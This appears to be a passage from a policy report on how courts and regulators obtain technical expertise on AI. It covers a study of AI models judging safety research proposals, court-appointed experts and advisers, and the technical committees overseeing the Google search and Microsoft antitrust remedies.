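The trial used GPT-4, which came before reasoning models that work through a problem before answering. The Decoder notes this and suggests that the measured gains are probably a minimum. Better models may well save judges more time, but a course could help less if those models take less skill to use. Some of the course's advice may already be out of date. The warning about open legal questions, for example, depended on how often GPT-4 invented answers. The habit of checking a source before relying on it should stay useful for much longer.

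### Whether AI can supply the judgment

If training doesn't give overseers enough technical judgment, AI might provide some of it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar skill by asking whether models can tell a strong proposal for AI safety research from a weaker one. Such proposals, like a developer's safety report, have no answer key, so the test uses experts' opinions.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten people with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four people assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one expert had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which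 left 92 pairs. Experts outside that discussion favoured the same proposal in their scores an estimated 77% of the time.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. The others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, which would score 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. It achieved this only at its highest reasoning effort, and scored 48% at its lowest. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

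Some of the models' mistakes would matter to a regulator. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question neatly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs written for the same question. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. But developers' reports to regulators are often answers to set questions, and a model with this bias could favour a report that answers the question neatly over one that is sound.

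The 77% figure overstates how well human experts would do in ordinary work, because the researchers selected clear cases. Before any discussion or selection, experts agreed on only 53% of comparisons. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that they had discussed and felt strongly confident about. Authorities could copy this process cheaply by asking two officials to assess a report separately, discuss their differences and record how sure they are.

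Other research suggests the same. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that AI judges of research proposals may reproduce people's average scores without consistently separating strong proposals from weak ones. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose and rank 415 experiments, which a separate program then tried to run. The models' top-ranked experiments did better than randomly chosen ones, but Kanke could not show that they did better than whichever experiment the model had written first.

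None of these tests used court evidence or a developer's risk report, so they are only indirect evidence about overseers. AI will probably be more useful for tasks where an official can check the answer, such as recalculating an error rate or listing the tests a report leaves out. Deciding whether a developer's argument is good enough is much closer to what TASTE measured.

Independence would be a problem even if the models improved. Anthropic was involved in creating the test and makes Claude, the model that did best on it. An official who asked Claude to evaluate Anthropic's safety report would be relying on Anthropic for both the facts and the judgment.

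## Technical advisers and court-appointed experts

American judges who lack the technical judgment a case needs have four main ways to get it from others: a tutorial given by the parties, a technical adviser, a court-appointed expert and a special master. Much of the procedure comes from patent lawsuits, because the Supreme Court decided in 1996 that judges, not juries, must interpret the technical claims in a patent. *Taming Patent*, Wiley's 2003 guide for federal judges, describes the average judge as an able lawyer who may never have taken a basic science course.

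In the 1940s, Judge Charles Clark spent a Sunday afternoon with the organist at Yale while deciding whether Cole Porter had copied another man's song, and he passed the organist's opinion on to the other judges. The federal code of conduct now generally forbids judges from discussing the merits of a case privately with outsiders, because the parties can't answer arguments they never hear. A judge who asks a chatbot how accurate face-matching programs are creates much the same problem.

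### Four ways to borrow expertise

In a tutorial, the parties teach the judge the basic technology before any hearing on the dispute. They usually exchange plain-language explanations and give a live presentation, often off the record. One judge whom Wiley quotes thinks it essential that the parties agree in writing that nobody will use these statements later in the case. Some parties make a video, which the judge can replay in private. A Los Angeles patent lawyer said in 2001 that a good half-hour video could easily cost $100,000.

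A tutorial works well for concepts that both sides accept, such as what training data are. But the sides teaching it both want to win, and neither will raise a point that hurts them both. If two AI developers sue each other and both advertise their scores on the same saturated benchmark, the judge may never learn from the tutorial that those scores mean little.

A technical adviser is a specialist who works for the judge on one case, like a law clerk with scientific training. The adviser explains the jargon and theory in the evidence and helps the judge think through the technical problems, but doesn't testify. Their conversations are private, and K&L Gates' *Behind the Curtain* (2016) points out that the jury need not know the adviser exists. In 1950, Judge Charles Wyzanski hired a Harvard economist as a law clerk to help with a complicated antitrust case against the United Shoe Machinery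 Corporation.

A court-appointed expert is a witness whom the court chooses under Evidence Rule 706. The judge can ask the parties for names but doesn't have to accept them. The expert must tell both sides about any findings. Either side can question the expert under oath before trial and cross-examine them at trial.

The judge also decides whether to tell jurors that the court chose the expert. Filewrapper's *Use of court-appointed expert not abuse of discretion* (2009) describes a patent trial in which the judge worried that jurors who couldn't follow the science would decide the case like a jousting contest. The judge appointed an expert, told the jurors that the expert was independent, and instructed them not to give the testimony extra weight for that reason. Judging by the article's title, the appointment survived an appeal.

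A special master takes over part of the court's own work, such as supervising the exchange of evidence. In a case about AI, a master might decide which chatbot conversations a developer has to hand over, and how the other side's experts may examine them without exposing users' secrets. A technical committee, like the one in the Google search case, checks whether a company is obeying an order after the court has ruled.

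| | Who chooses | Who pays | Can the parties see and challenge the advice? | What can the judge do with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | The parties choose the teachers; the judge and parties agree on the format | The parties | Yes, each side hears and can answer the other | Learn the background, normally without treating it as evidence |
| Technical adviser | The judge, preferably after consulting the parties | Usually the parties, occasionally the court system | Only what the judge discloses; no cross-examination | Use it to understand the evidence, but not as evidence |
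| Rule 706 expert | The judge, with or without nominations from the parties | The parties, in shares the judge sets; public funds in criminal and land-seizure cases | Yes, including by cross-examination | Rely on it as evidence |
| Special master | The judge, after hearing the parties | Usually the parties | Yes, they can object to the master's findings | Adopt, change or reject the findings |

### How the four would work in an AI case

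Suppose older job applicants sue the maker of a program that ranks applications, saying it marks down people over 50. The company denies this and has replaced the underlying model twice since the applicants were rejected.

The judge might begin by hearing a tutorial on how such programs learn to rank people and what a bias audit measures. A special master could then find out whether the company still has the version that ranked these applicants and, if so, arrange for both sides to test it under a confidentiality agreement.

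Next, the parties' experts disagree. The company's expert says the gap between age groups disappears after adjusting for how recently applicants used certain software. The applicants' expert replies that recent use of that software is a stand-in for age. A technical adviser could explain to the judge why adding one factor to an analysis can make a gap disappear, and why that doesn't settle whether the factor is fair. The adviser could not run the program privately and report the result. If the judge wanted a new test, such as submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the year of graduation, a Rule 706 expert would have to run it and answer questions about it.

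Two older cases show how much or how little a court can ask of such an expert. In a dispute over contaminated drinking water in Colorado, the residents' experts had estimated exposure to a chemical over 11 years from a single measurement. The judge asked the court's expert only whether scientists would accept that method of estimating exposure, not whether the chemical had made anyone ill. The expert, a specialist in geochemistry and hydrology, said the method was unsound, and the residents lost because they had no other evidence of exposure.

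In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a software copyright case from the early 1990s, a computer science professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explained the programs, criticized the legal test that courts were using to compare them, and proposed another, which the judge adopted. The appeals court accepted the professor's role because the judge had still made the final decision.

The narrower approach will usually be better for AI. A judge might ask whether an accuracy rate measured on one version of a program is evidence of how the next version will perform, which is much like the question about the water sample. An expert can answer it without deciding who should win, and the parties can see exactly what they need to challenge. An expert who explains the technology and also suggests the law that should govern it has far more power over the result, and a judge who needs that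 much help is poorly equipped to notice a mistake.

### Two decisions on private advisers

*Reilly v. United States* arose from a birth at a naval hospital, where a doctor's negligence left a baby with severe brain damage. The government admitted fault, so the trial judge, Raymond Pettine, had to calculate damages for about 70 years of care and lost earnings. He approached several economists for help without telling the lawyers. One declined, having already discussed the case with the family's lawyer. The government learned of the search by accident when one of its lawyers called the same economist.

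Pettine then told both sides about the plan, and the government didn't object. A different economist, Arthur Mead, met with him for two short conferences. Pettine awarded the family about $11 million, and the government complained that it had never been able to question Mead.

In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), the appeals court rejected the complaint. Judge Selya reasoned that Rule 706 covers expert witnesses, not technical advisers, and that there is no point in cross-examining an adviser who supplies no evidence. The power to appoint advisers comes from the courts' inherent authority to get the help they need, which the Supreme Court recognized in 1920. Advisers may not brief the judge on the law, look for facts outside the evidence, or decide the case. Selya expected suitable cases to be very rare.

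The opinion also recommended safeguards for the future. A judge should name the candidate in advance so that the parties can object to bias or inexperience. The judge should set out the adviser's duties in writing, or explain them on the record with the lawyers present, and the adviser should swear at the end to having followed them. Pettine had not fully taken any of these steps, but the government did not complain until it had lost, and Selya held that this was too late.

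*TechSearch v. Intel*, 14 years later, turned similar advice into something closer to a procedure. TechSearch had bought a patent on a way of making one computer processor behave like another, and claimed that Intel's chips infringed it. Judge William Orrick appointed Anthony Hearn as an adviser, after a search through contacts at the RAND research institute, and ruled for Intel before trial. On appeal, Judge Gajarsa (2002), in *TechSearch, L.L.C. v. Intel Corp*, set out four guidelines for trial judges:

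- Choose a neutral adviser by a fair and open procedure, and deal with any claim that the candidate is biased or unqualified.
- Define the adviser's duties, presumably in a document that all parties can see.
- Guard against information from outside the evidence in the case.
- Make clear what the adviser taught the judge, perhaps through a report or other record.

The case showed how hard such limits are to enforce. Hearn had bought computer equipment and software, billed the court for "research", and never filed the promised statement of compliance with the rules. TechSearch suspected secret experiments. The appeals court saw no convincing evidence of any, and excused the missing statement partly because Orrick had appointed Hearn before the guidance existed. The decision may have been fair to Orrick, but TechSearch had little chance of finding better evidence because it couldn't question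 Hearn.

Judge Timothy Dyk agreed with the result but suspected that the adviser had influenced Orrick's analysis too heavily. Gajarsa also repeated another judge's warning that a judge can recognize bad legal advice from a law clerk but is poorly equipped to recognize bad technical advice. The opinion therefore suggested that appeals courts might need stronger safeguards, or might even disallow advisers, when a judge decides the facts without a jury.

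### Whether private advice can be made safe

Defenders of advisers reply that judges already discuss cases privately with law clerks. An adviser can help the judge follow the witnesses' testimony, and the witnesses still face cross-examination. A frank conversation also lets a judge ask elementary questions without embarrassment. Selya declined to require a written report in every case partly because the requirement might inhibit such conversations.

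According to Wiley, Judge Ronald Whyte suggested a compromise in which the adviser takes notes on the judge's questions, gives them to the parties and lets them respond. If the adviser has misunderstood something, the parties' own experts can then say so before the judge decides. The judge and adviser will talk a little less freely, but that seems acceptable when a single wrong explanation could decide the case.

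Disclosure matters especially for AI because the rule about outside information is harder to apply. Under the *TechSearch* guidelines, advisers may use their background knowledge of the technology but may not rely on facts from outside the record. The difference is usually clear for a mature subject, but background knowledge of AI includes developments from the past month. Suppose an adviser mentions that the newest models no longer make the kind of error that a witness described. A specialist would consider this common knowledge, but for the party that called the witness it is new evidence, possibly wrong, which nobody has had a chance to dispute.

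It is therefore fairly safe for a judge to rely on a private adviser to explain durable concepts, such as error rates and sampling, which any competent specialist would explain in much the same way. But if the decision depends on what a particular system can do now, or could do two years ago, the judge should get the answer from a witness whom both sides can question.

### How often judges appoint experts

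The best-known study of court-appointed experts is the Federal Judicial Center's *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993), which examined why judges so seldom appointed experts under Rule 706. In January 1988, Cecil and Willging sent a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 (80%) replied. They also interviewed 68 of the judges who had appointed an expert, for about half an hour each, and some who had not.

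Only 86 judges, or 20% of those who replied, had ever appointed an expert under the rule. Of these, 45 had done so once and four in ten or more cases. Cecil and Willging estimated about 225 appointments in all. A computer search of published decisions at the time found only 47 that made an appointment or discussed one at length, because many cases settle and leave no published opinion. Searching published rulings will therefore probably miss most court-appointed AI experts.

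The survey predates both *Daubert* and today's AI, so its 20% figure is not an estimate of current practice, though Wiley still relied on it in 2003.

Judges were reluctant to appoint experts even though 87% of those who answered the question thought such experts would help in at least some types of case. They named patent cases most often. When Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, allowing more than one reason, 50 said that appointing an expert was an extraordinary step and 39 cited respect for the adversarial system, in which the parties, not the judge, find and present the evidence. Fourteen mentioned difficulty finding a suitable neutral expert, and 14 mentioned payment.

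Timing was another obstacle. The parties seldom suggest that the court appoint an expert, since each would rather rely on its own, and in 54 of 61 cases the judge suggested it. Some judges did not realize they needed help until just before the trial, when it was too late to find anyone. A judge has to know something about a subject to recognize early that the parties' experts will not make it clear.

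Among judges who had appointed experts, 63 of the 65 who answered said they were pleased with them, and the other two had not ruled out appointing an expert again. This is evidence of satisfaction, the lowest of Kirkpatrick's levels, and it comes from judges assessing their own choice of expert.

In the same study, 58 judges answered a question about whether the court had resolved the disputed issue in line with the expert's advice or testimony. Fifty-one said yes and two said no. The other five said that the expert had only explained the issues, or that they had combined the expert's information with other evidence. Critics can reasonably see the 51 yes answers as a sign that the expert decides the case, although 21 of those judges volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or even the most important one.

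We would also expect high agreement if everything worked well. Judges mostly appointed experts when the parties' witnesses contradicted each other completely or when one side had no credible witness, so a competent neutral opinion should have been decisive. Suppose, for illustration, that court experts are wrong in 10% of cases. A judge who follows them blindly will agree with them every time, while one who catches half of their mistakes and never rejects good advice will agree 95% of the time, a difference of about three cases out of 58. The survey couldn't have distinguished careful judges from credulous ones, and it didn't measure whether the experts were right.

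### Who can afford it

Payment causes trouble because the judge appoints the expert but the parties usually pay. Most judges in the study split the fee between the parties and let the winner recover its share. Clients who are already paying for their own expert dislike paying for another, especially one who may lose them the case. Advisers can also be expensive. In a 1996 lawsuit over breast implants, the parties paid about $76,000 for a group of them.

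Such sums are small in a dispute between large companies, but a rejected job applicant can't pay them. A neutral expert may be most useful when one side can't afford its own. Thirteen of the 45 judges who had made one appointment did so in a case where at least one party had offered no expert evidence, typically for lack of money. Rule 706 lets a judge make the richer party pay the whole fee in advance, but Cecil and Willging found that a party's poverty still often obstructed appointments.

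Appointing an expert is easier in federal criminal cases, because public funds can pay. This matters for AI because prosecutors, among others, present its output without an expert. A judge who doubts a face-matching program could appoint someone to examine its error rate without charging the defendant. The money comes from the Department of Justice, which also brings the prosecution, so the judge should set the expert's fee and instructions without involving the prosecutors.

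### Judges with technical training

Courts can also develop expertise among their own judges. The least drastic way is to send technical cases to judges who want them. From 2011 to 2021, a pilot programme in selected US district courts let judges pass patent cases to colleagues who had volunteered to hear them. This gives the volunteers more practice, but that may not be enough, since Baye and Wright found that handling more antitrust cases made little difference to how often parties appealed.

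Germany's Federal Patent Court, which decides whether patents are valid, has judges with degrees in science or engineering as well as judges trained in law. In a suit to invalidate a patent, three of the five judges are technically trained. They have the same vote as the legally trained judges, so the court doesn't need an outside expert to explain what an engineer would have found obvious. Infringement cases go to separate civil courts, which have no technical judges.

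Kumar's *Judging Patents* argues that European patent courts with technical judges decide cases faster, get unbiased information and are probably more accurate. These courts also differ from American ones in other ways, such as deciding cases without juries, so a simple comparison of speed can't show how much the technical judges contribute. Accuracy is even harder to compare, so the claim about it needs the "probably". By one disputed estimate, which Wiley cites, the US appeals court for patents overturned 37.3% of trial judges' interpretations of patent claims. That suggests generalist judges struggle, although a reversal shows only that a higher court disagreed.

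The model would also need changes to work for AI. A patent judge assesses an invention against what specialists knew when the inventor applied, so knowledge of older technology stays useful. A judge in an AI case might have to assess a system released that year. Technical judges' knowledge of current AI systems would go out of date, so the court would still need outside witnesses, though it would be much better at questioning them.

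Permanent technical staff are a compromise between technical judges and experts brought in for a single case. A US government board that decides disputes over public contracts wanted to employ full-time engineers to answer its members' questions. The Department of Justice (1981) advised that the board could do so, and that it need not show the parties the engineers' analysis of the evidence. But if the engineers' advice added new facts, a court might order the board to disclose it. Courts later drew nearly the same line for private advisers, and permanent staff working on AI would find it just as hard to keep to. They would at least be available from the first day of a case, which would solve the timing problem that Cecil and Willging found.

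### Finding neutral experts on AI

Only six of the 66 judges who had appointed experts reported difficulty finding one, although judges who searched and gave up would not appear in that figure. In 41 of the 66 appointments, the judge chose the expert without suggestions from the parties, and in 29 of those the judge relied on personal or professional contacts. Cecil and Willging found no sign that this did harm, but they warned that a judge's acquaintances may be neither neutral nor well informed. A judge who used to represent technology companies, for example, will mostly know the experts those companies hired.

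AI makes neutral experts harder to find. Cecil and Willging define a neutral expert as someone who can answer from accepted knowledge without regard to either party's interests, which rules out people with significant financial, professional or ideological interests in the issue. Many of the people who best understand the newest systems work for a developer. Others used to work for one, own shares in one, or depend on one for research money or free computing. Critics of the industry may have publicly committed to a view of its products. In a lawsuit against one developer, ties to a rival can matter as much as ties to the defendant.

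Many disputes about AI evidence don't require an expert who has built a leading model. A statistician can say whether a test on sharp passport photographs supports a claim about blurred camera images, and a software engineer can say whether a company kept adequate records of its updates. A judge can appoint experts like these, who need no connection to a developer, and look for a specialist in current models only for the few questions that require one.

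When the case does need such a person, judges should ask detailed questions about past employers, consulting, shares, grants and free access to computing. Academics who have never worked for a court may not realize how thorough this check must be. Wiley points judges to a published questionnaire on conflicts of interest. The parties should see the answers, because they have good reason to look for ties the candidate forgot to mention, and a party that had the chance to object will find it harder to complain later.

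If no expert is free of ties, appointing two with different ties may be better than appointing one who only seems independent. Rule 706 allows a judge to appoint several experts, and judges used panels of them in the breast implant lawsuits. A judge could appoint one person who has worked for developers and one who has spent years finding faults in developers' systems, and ask them to write down what they agree on. The judge could probably rely on the points both accept, and the rest would go to cross-examination. This costs more, and both experts can miss the same problem, but the judge would no longer have to decide which expert is neutral.

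Standing lists of experts could save judges from having to search for one in every case. By 2000, the American Association for the Advancement of Science had launched a service to help judges find independent scientists. In Los Angeles, fewer than a dozen court-appointed psychiatrists evaluate whether criminal defendants are mentally fit to stand trial. Wiley, who was a judge there, found that the lawyers on both sides knew and trusted the psychiatrists, and usually settled the issue in line with their evaluations.

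A similar list for AI would have to change more often. The psychiatrists earn trust by doing the same task for years, but an AI specialist's knowledge would gradually go out of date if they did only court work. Courts could appoint specialists for two or three years and expect them to keep their research jobs. The courts would have to accept that some members will have current ties to developers, disclose those ties, and keep each member off cases involving developers they have ties to.

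## The technical committee in the Google search case

Advisers, court-appointed experts and special masters mostly help a judge while a case is undecided. If the judge orders a technology company to change its behaviour for several years, someone has to check that it complies. In the US government's search monopoly case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta gave much of this work to a standing committee of five specialists. The case also shows how much a technology can change during a single lawsuit.

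### How generative AI changed the case

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over the contracts that made it the default search engine on most phones and browsers. The trial on whether Google had broken the law ran from September to November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. Although ChatGPT had been public since November 2022, Mehta (2025) recalled in *United States v. Google LLC* that no witness at that trial had testified that generative AI posed a near-term threat to search engines.

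In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained two monopolies, in search and in the text advertisements beside search results. The hearing on remedies opened in April 2025, 17 months after the first trial ended. Its first witness put generative AI "front and center". By then tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they would once have searched for. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

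In his remedies opinion of 2 September 2025, Mehta aimed to keep Google from extending its dominance from search to AI, as well as to help rival search engines. Google may no longer make exclusive deals for its Gemini chatbot app, and AI companies can apply for the search data Google must share.

The court could adjust because the parties had asked it to hear the two phases separately. If Mehta had chosen the remedies on the 2023 evidence alone, the order would probably not have covered chatbots. But the second hearing updated the court's knowledge only to spring 2025. The opinion's figure of about 85% for OpenAI's share of the US market came from OpenAI's own calculation for December 2024, so it was a year old when Mehta signed the final judgment on 5 December 2025. Shortly afterwards, Apple agreed to build Gemini into Siri, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust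 Case Can Work*.

An order that lasts six years also needs a definition of AI that will last as long. The plaintiffs (the federal government and the states) wanted to cover any product that uses generative AI, which would have included Google's photo and email software. Google proposed several narrow categories. In the *Memorandum Opinion* issued with the judgment (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Mehta took the plaintiffs' wording but limited it to products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from publicly available information.

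A definition based on what people use a product for will probably last longer than one based on the kind of output it produces, like the one in draft Rule 707. Lawyers could still argue about whether a use-based definition covers an AI agent that books a flight without anyone asking it a question.

### The committee's members and powers

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires the members to have, between them, expertise in "some combination" of software engineering, information retrieval, AI, economics, behavioural science, and data privacy and security. The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member. A majority of those three chooses the other two, so the plaintiffs' nominees can outvote Google's. Either side can object to a candidate only for failing to meet the requirements on expertise or conflicts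 of interest.

The conflict rules are strict. Unless the court makes an exception, members:

- may not have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before their appointment
- may not have been a consultant or expert witness for any party in the case
- may not work for Google or a competitor while they serve, or for a year afterwards

"Competitor" includes anyone who offers, or might soon offer, a search engine or a general-purpose chatbot in the United States. The list the two sides proposed in August 2026 includes Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity. An engineer who joins the committee therefore cannot work for most of the leading AI employers for a year after leaving it.

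The rules protect independence but make members' knowledge less current. Someone who left an AI developer six months before appointment and serves a three-year term will have been away for three and a half years by the end. With the 12-month half-life assumed earlier, that person would keep about 9% of their perishable knowledge if they learned nothing on the job. In practice they will learn a great deal while serving, but most of it will be about Google.

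Members can interview Google's employees, copy documents, enter its buildings and use its systems. After signing a confidentiality agreement, they can also study and experiment with Google's source code and algorithms. With the plaintiffs' approval, they can hire staff and consultants, who must meet the same conflict rules. Google pays for all of this.

On most questions, though, the committee only advises:

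| Question | The committee's part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| What data security must competitors have? | Recommends standards and audits competitors | The plaintiffs |
| Which competitors qualify for Google's data and services? | Advises on their business plans and designs the yearly recertification | The plaintiffs |
| How should Google protect users' privacy when it shares their data? | Advises | The plaintiffs |
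| How often must Google share user data? | Advises | The judge |
| How quickly must competitors stop relying on Google's search results? | Advises | The judge |
| What should the licences for data, search results and advertisements contain? | Drafts templates with the plaintiffs | The judge receives the templates |
| Has Google broken the order? | Investigates complaints and proposes a cure | The judge, if the plaintiffs take Google to court |

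Answering these questions takes technical as well as legal knowledge. The user data show what people searched for and what they did with the results. If Google removes too little, a competitor might be able to identify individuals, but removing too much will make the data useless for improving a search engine. Deciding how much to remove takes someone who can test both risks on the actual data.

The committee reports in writing to the plaintiffs every three months for three years, and then every six months. The plaintiffs can use its reports as evidence if they accuse Google of breaking the order, but nobody can make a member testify. Google can challenge a recommendation before the judge but can't cross-examine the people who wrote it, though it could cross-examine a Rule 706 expert.

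### Sixty-eight days of contracts

The judgment called for a full committee within 60 days, by 3 February 2026. Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January: Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive, as chair; Gerry Campbell, a former AOL executive; and John Abowd, an economics professor at Cornell whom Google chose. They became fully engaged only on 30 March, 68 days after their appointment, after negotiating contracts covering their services, confidentiality and protection against legal claims.

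The two sides disagreed about the members' hours and pay. PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Seeks Clarity on Roles and Pay for Oversight Panel* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs wanted full-time members with salaries like those of senior Silicon Valley executives. Google wanted part-time members who would earn about as much as the expert witnesses in the case. The judgment already gave these members three-year terms, but Google's lawyer argued for one-year terms, saying that most of the work would come in the first year. Mehta asked whether yearly terms would mean negotiating pay again within months.

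Google had an obvious interest in a cheaper and less permanent committee, but its argument about the workload had some merit, since drafting licences and certifying competitors will take the most effort at the start. Keeping the same members and varying the number of staff with the workload would be better, because new members would have to learn Google's systems from scratch.

In May, Mehta approved the last two members, Dirk Bergemann and CJ Saretto, more than three months after the deadline. According to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*, Bergemann is a Yale professor who studies online markets and advertising auctions, and Saretto is chief technology officer at Axiom, a legal services company. Saretto worked at Microsoft until 2015. The committee has two economists and three people from technology companies, so it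 seems well suited to questions about markets and data. For questions about the newest AI techniques, it will probably depend on the staff it hires.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) describes the members' first five weeks. They formed a legal entity, recruited people to run accounts and human resources, drew up a budget and began setting up secure computers. They sent their first invoices to Google on 8 April and confirmed on 28 April that they had been paid.

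Google was slower with some requests than with others. On 2 April the plaintiffs forwarded the members' request for an interview about data security and a list of the laws Google thought applied. A month later Google had supplied neither. But when the members demanded documents about its existing search licences on 27 April, Google produced a first batch in four days. This account comes from Google's opponents, and one unanswered request does not prove that Google was stalling. The members also needed an agreement before they could inspect source code. It was still unfinished in early May, when the plaintiffs were reviewing a draft Google had sent three weeks earlier.

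Mehta had expected delays. The order's six-year term includes a year, which is a long time in AI, for setting up the committee and its procedures.

### Who may see what

The most serious dispute was over Google's access to its competitors' confidential information. To qualify for Google's data, a company has to show the committee and the plaintiffs its plans for competing with Google. The plaintiffs proposed that Google see such information only if it appeared in the committee's final recommendations or if the Justice Department approved a limited request. An executive at DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, warned that giving Google a "seat at the table" would let it see the business plans of companies hoping to compete with it.

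Google replied that it could not contest a recommendation without seeing the evidence for it, and that shutting it out would deny it due process. This objection resembles the complaint about private technical advisers in *Reilly* and *TechSearch*. It has some merit, because if the committee wrongly certifies a company with poor security, the company could leak data about Google's users.

According to the Department of Justice, the two sides had at least agreed by 20 May on steps for handling recommendations, with timelines that vary by subject. At a June hearing, Mehta said Google deserved more information about the committee, as May (2026) reports in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. He was wary of a "battle royale" over the committee but predicted that the court could settle future disputes very quickly.

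A reasonable compromise in such disputes is to show sensitive documents only to the company's outside lawyers and experts, who promise not to pass them on. That would let Google challenge a mistake about data security without its managers reading a rival's plans. It would not reassure every competitor, and some may decide that Google's data are not worth the risk of disclosure.

### The state of the case at the end of 2026

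In mid-August, lawyers were still working out the staff's terms of employment. In their *Joint Status Report* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice and Google agreed that nobody should be able to make staff testify about their work for the committee, and proposed a procedure for deciding which later jobs staff could take. They had not settled how Google would protect members and staff against legal claims. These terms affect recruitment because good engineers will hesitate to take a job without knowing where they can work next.

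By the autumn the parties had moved on to disputing the remedies themselves. Google told the court that the plaintiffs were demanding measures beyond what Mehta had ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

In the spring, the plaintiffs expected competitors to begin receiving data and search results in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. User data could take longer, because once the plaintiffs have chosen the privacy safeguards, Google has up to six months to put them in place. If the plaintiffs chose the safeguards this December, Google would have until June 2027. It is therefore too early to know whether the committee's work will help anyone compete with Google.

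Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court in Washington to overturn the monopoly ruling. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want to keep that ruling and stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The two sides jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

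If Google wins its appeal completely, the committee will lose its purpose, perhaps before any competitor has benefited. In May, Mehta refused to pause the remedies during the appeal because they were still months from taking effect. The plaintiffs must give 45 days' notice before the first competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a pause.

### The Microsoft committee

Mehta's order follows a model from the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft. In November 2002 a court approved a settlement that created a three-member technical committee. Among other things, the settlement required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows computers used to exchange data with servers, and to document them well enough for rivals to build compatible software.

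*Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the Microsoft committee "instrumental" in making the remedies work. The committee had a presence at Microsoft's offices and could interview employees, read source code and test products. It also turned the order's broad language into benchmarks that the court could measure.

The order against Google will need similar benchmarks. It requires Google to send search results to competitors with speed and reliability "functionally equivalent" to what its other customers get. If Google typically answered other customers in 200 milliseconds and a new competitor in 260, a lawyer would need an engineer's help to decide whether that broke the order. The engineer could find out whether users notice the difference and whether the competitor's own equipment causes it, and then propose a limit. Arnao and colleagues recommend setting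 such measures early and testing Google's systems before competitors depend on them.

The Microsoft order worked less well than this praise suggests. It was due to end in November 2007, but Microsoft still had not produced complete and accurate documentation, so Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended it by two years. After a further extension, it expired in May 2011, eight and a half years after it began.

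The committee's engineers could show that Microsoft's documentation was inadequate, which a judge could hardly have established alone, and this gave the court grounds for keeping the order in force. But after five years of close inspection, Microsoft still had not finished the work. Nobody knows how long it would have taken without a committee, so the case is good evidence that a committee can detect poor compliance but weaker evidence that it can speed up compliance.

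Arnao and colleagues' enthusiasm should also be discounted somewhat, because their contributors include an employee of DuckDuckGo, which wants access to Google's data, and an employee of adMarketplace, a search advertising company.

The Microsoft order was mostly about personal computers, and by the time it expired people were rapidly switching to smartphones. A committee can check whether a company follows an order, but only the court can change the order if the market has moved. Mehta seems alert to this. According to Sharma, he was already wondering at a hearing in April 2026 whether the remedies would need fixes.

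### What a standing committee adds, and what it costs

A single adviser brings the knowledge they have when appointed, but a committee can replace its staff as the work and the technology change. Its members provide continuity, and new staff can bring knowledge that is only months old. The committee might need privacy engineers this year to decide how to share user data, and specialists in AI agents in 2029 if most searches by then come from software acting for people. Arnao and colleagues expect its staffing to rise and fall with these needs, as it did in the Microsoft case.

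Unlike a technical adviser, the committee can also look for evidence itself. If Google says that sharing certain data more often is technically impossible, the committee's engineers can examine the system and ask the people who run it. This keeps their knowledge more current than any course or manual could, because they can examine the version of the software that Google is using that week.

The committee's conclusions can still be disputed. In a separate case about Google's app store, another technical committee accepted Google's plan to list rival app stores on a different page from its own search results. According to MLex's *Google, Epic raise app store antitrust compliance dispute with US judge* (2026), Epic, the games company that had sued Google, objected that the committee's reasons contradicted the trial evidence. The judge therefore still had to consider the issue.

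Before Mehta decided on the remedies, two industry groups that support Google argued in the *Brief of Chamber of Progress and Computer Communications Industry Association* (2025) that the committee the plaintiffs proposed would probably impede new technologies. That could happen if Google had to wait for approval before every product change. The final judgment does not give the committee a general power to approve products, so this risk looks modest, though answering the committee's questions will still take up engineers' time.

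Five highly paid members with their own staff, offices and secure computers make sense for a company of Google's size and an order that affects a whole market, but the expense is hard to justify in an ordinary case.

The committee depends on Google for money, but the court's order makes this less dangerous. Failing to pay promptly would violate the order. If Google thinks a bill is unreasonable, it has to prove this to the judge and set the disputed money aside in the meantime. It usually has to pay the committee's legal costs even if it wins the argument. Google's control over information is a bigger problem, because the committee's engineers can't ask to inspect a system they don't know exists. This is a good reason to have staff work on site, as the Microsoft committee's did, so that they can learn from ordinary conversations what to ask for.

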